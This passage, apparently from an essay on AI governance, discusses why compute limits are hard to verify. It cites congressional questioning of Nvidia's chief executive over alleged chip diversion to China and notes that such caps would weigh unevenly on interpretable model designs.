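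Even counting chips is difficult. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of it. He had earlier claimed to have counted every chip shipped to Megaspeed, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether he really had.

A limit on computation is probably still the easiest rule to verify, but it would not favour all safer designs equally. A short decision tree would never come near the limit, while OpenAI's interpretable sparse models would reach it before ordinary models of the same ability because they need far more computation. Countries could exempt interpretable models, but inspectors would then have to examine the design as well as count the chips.
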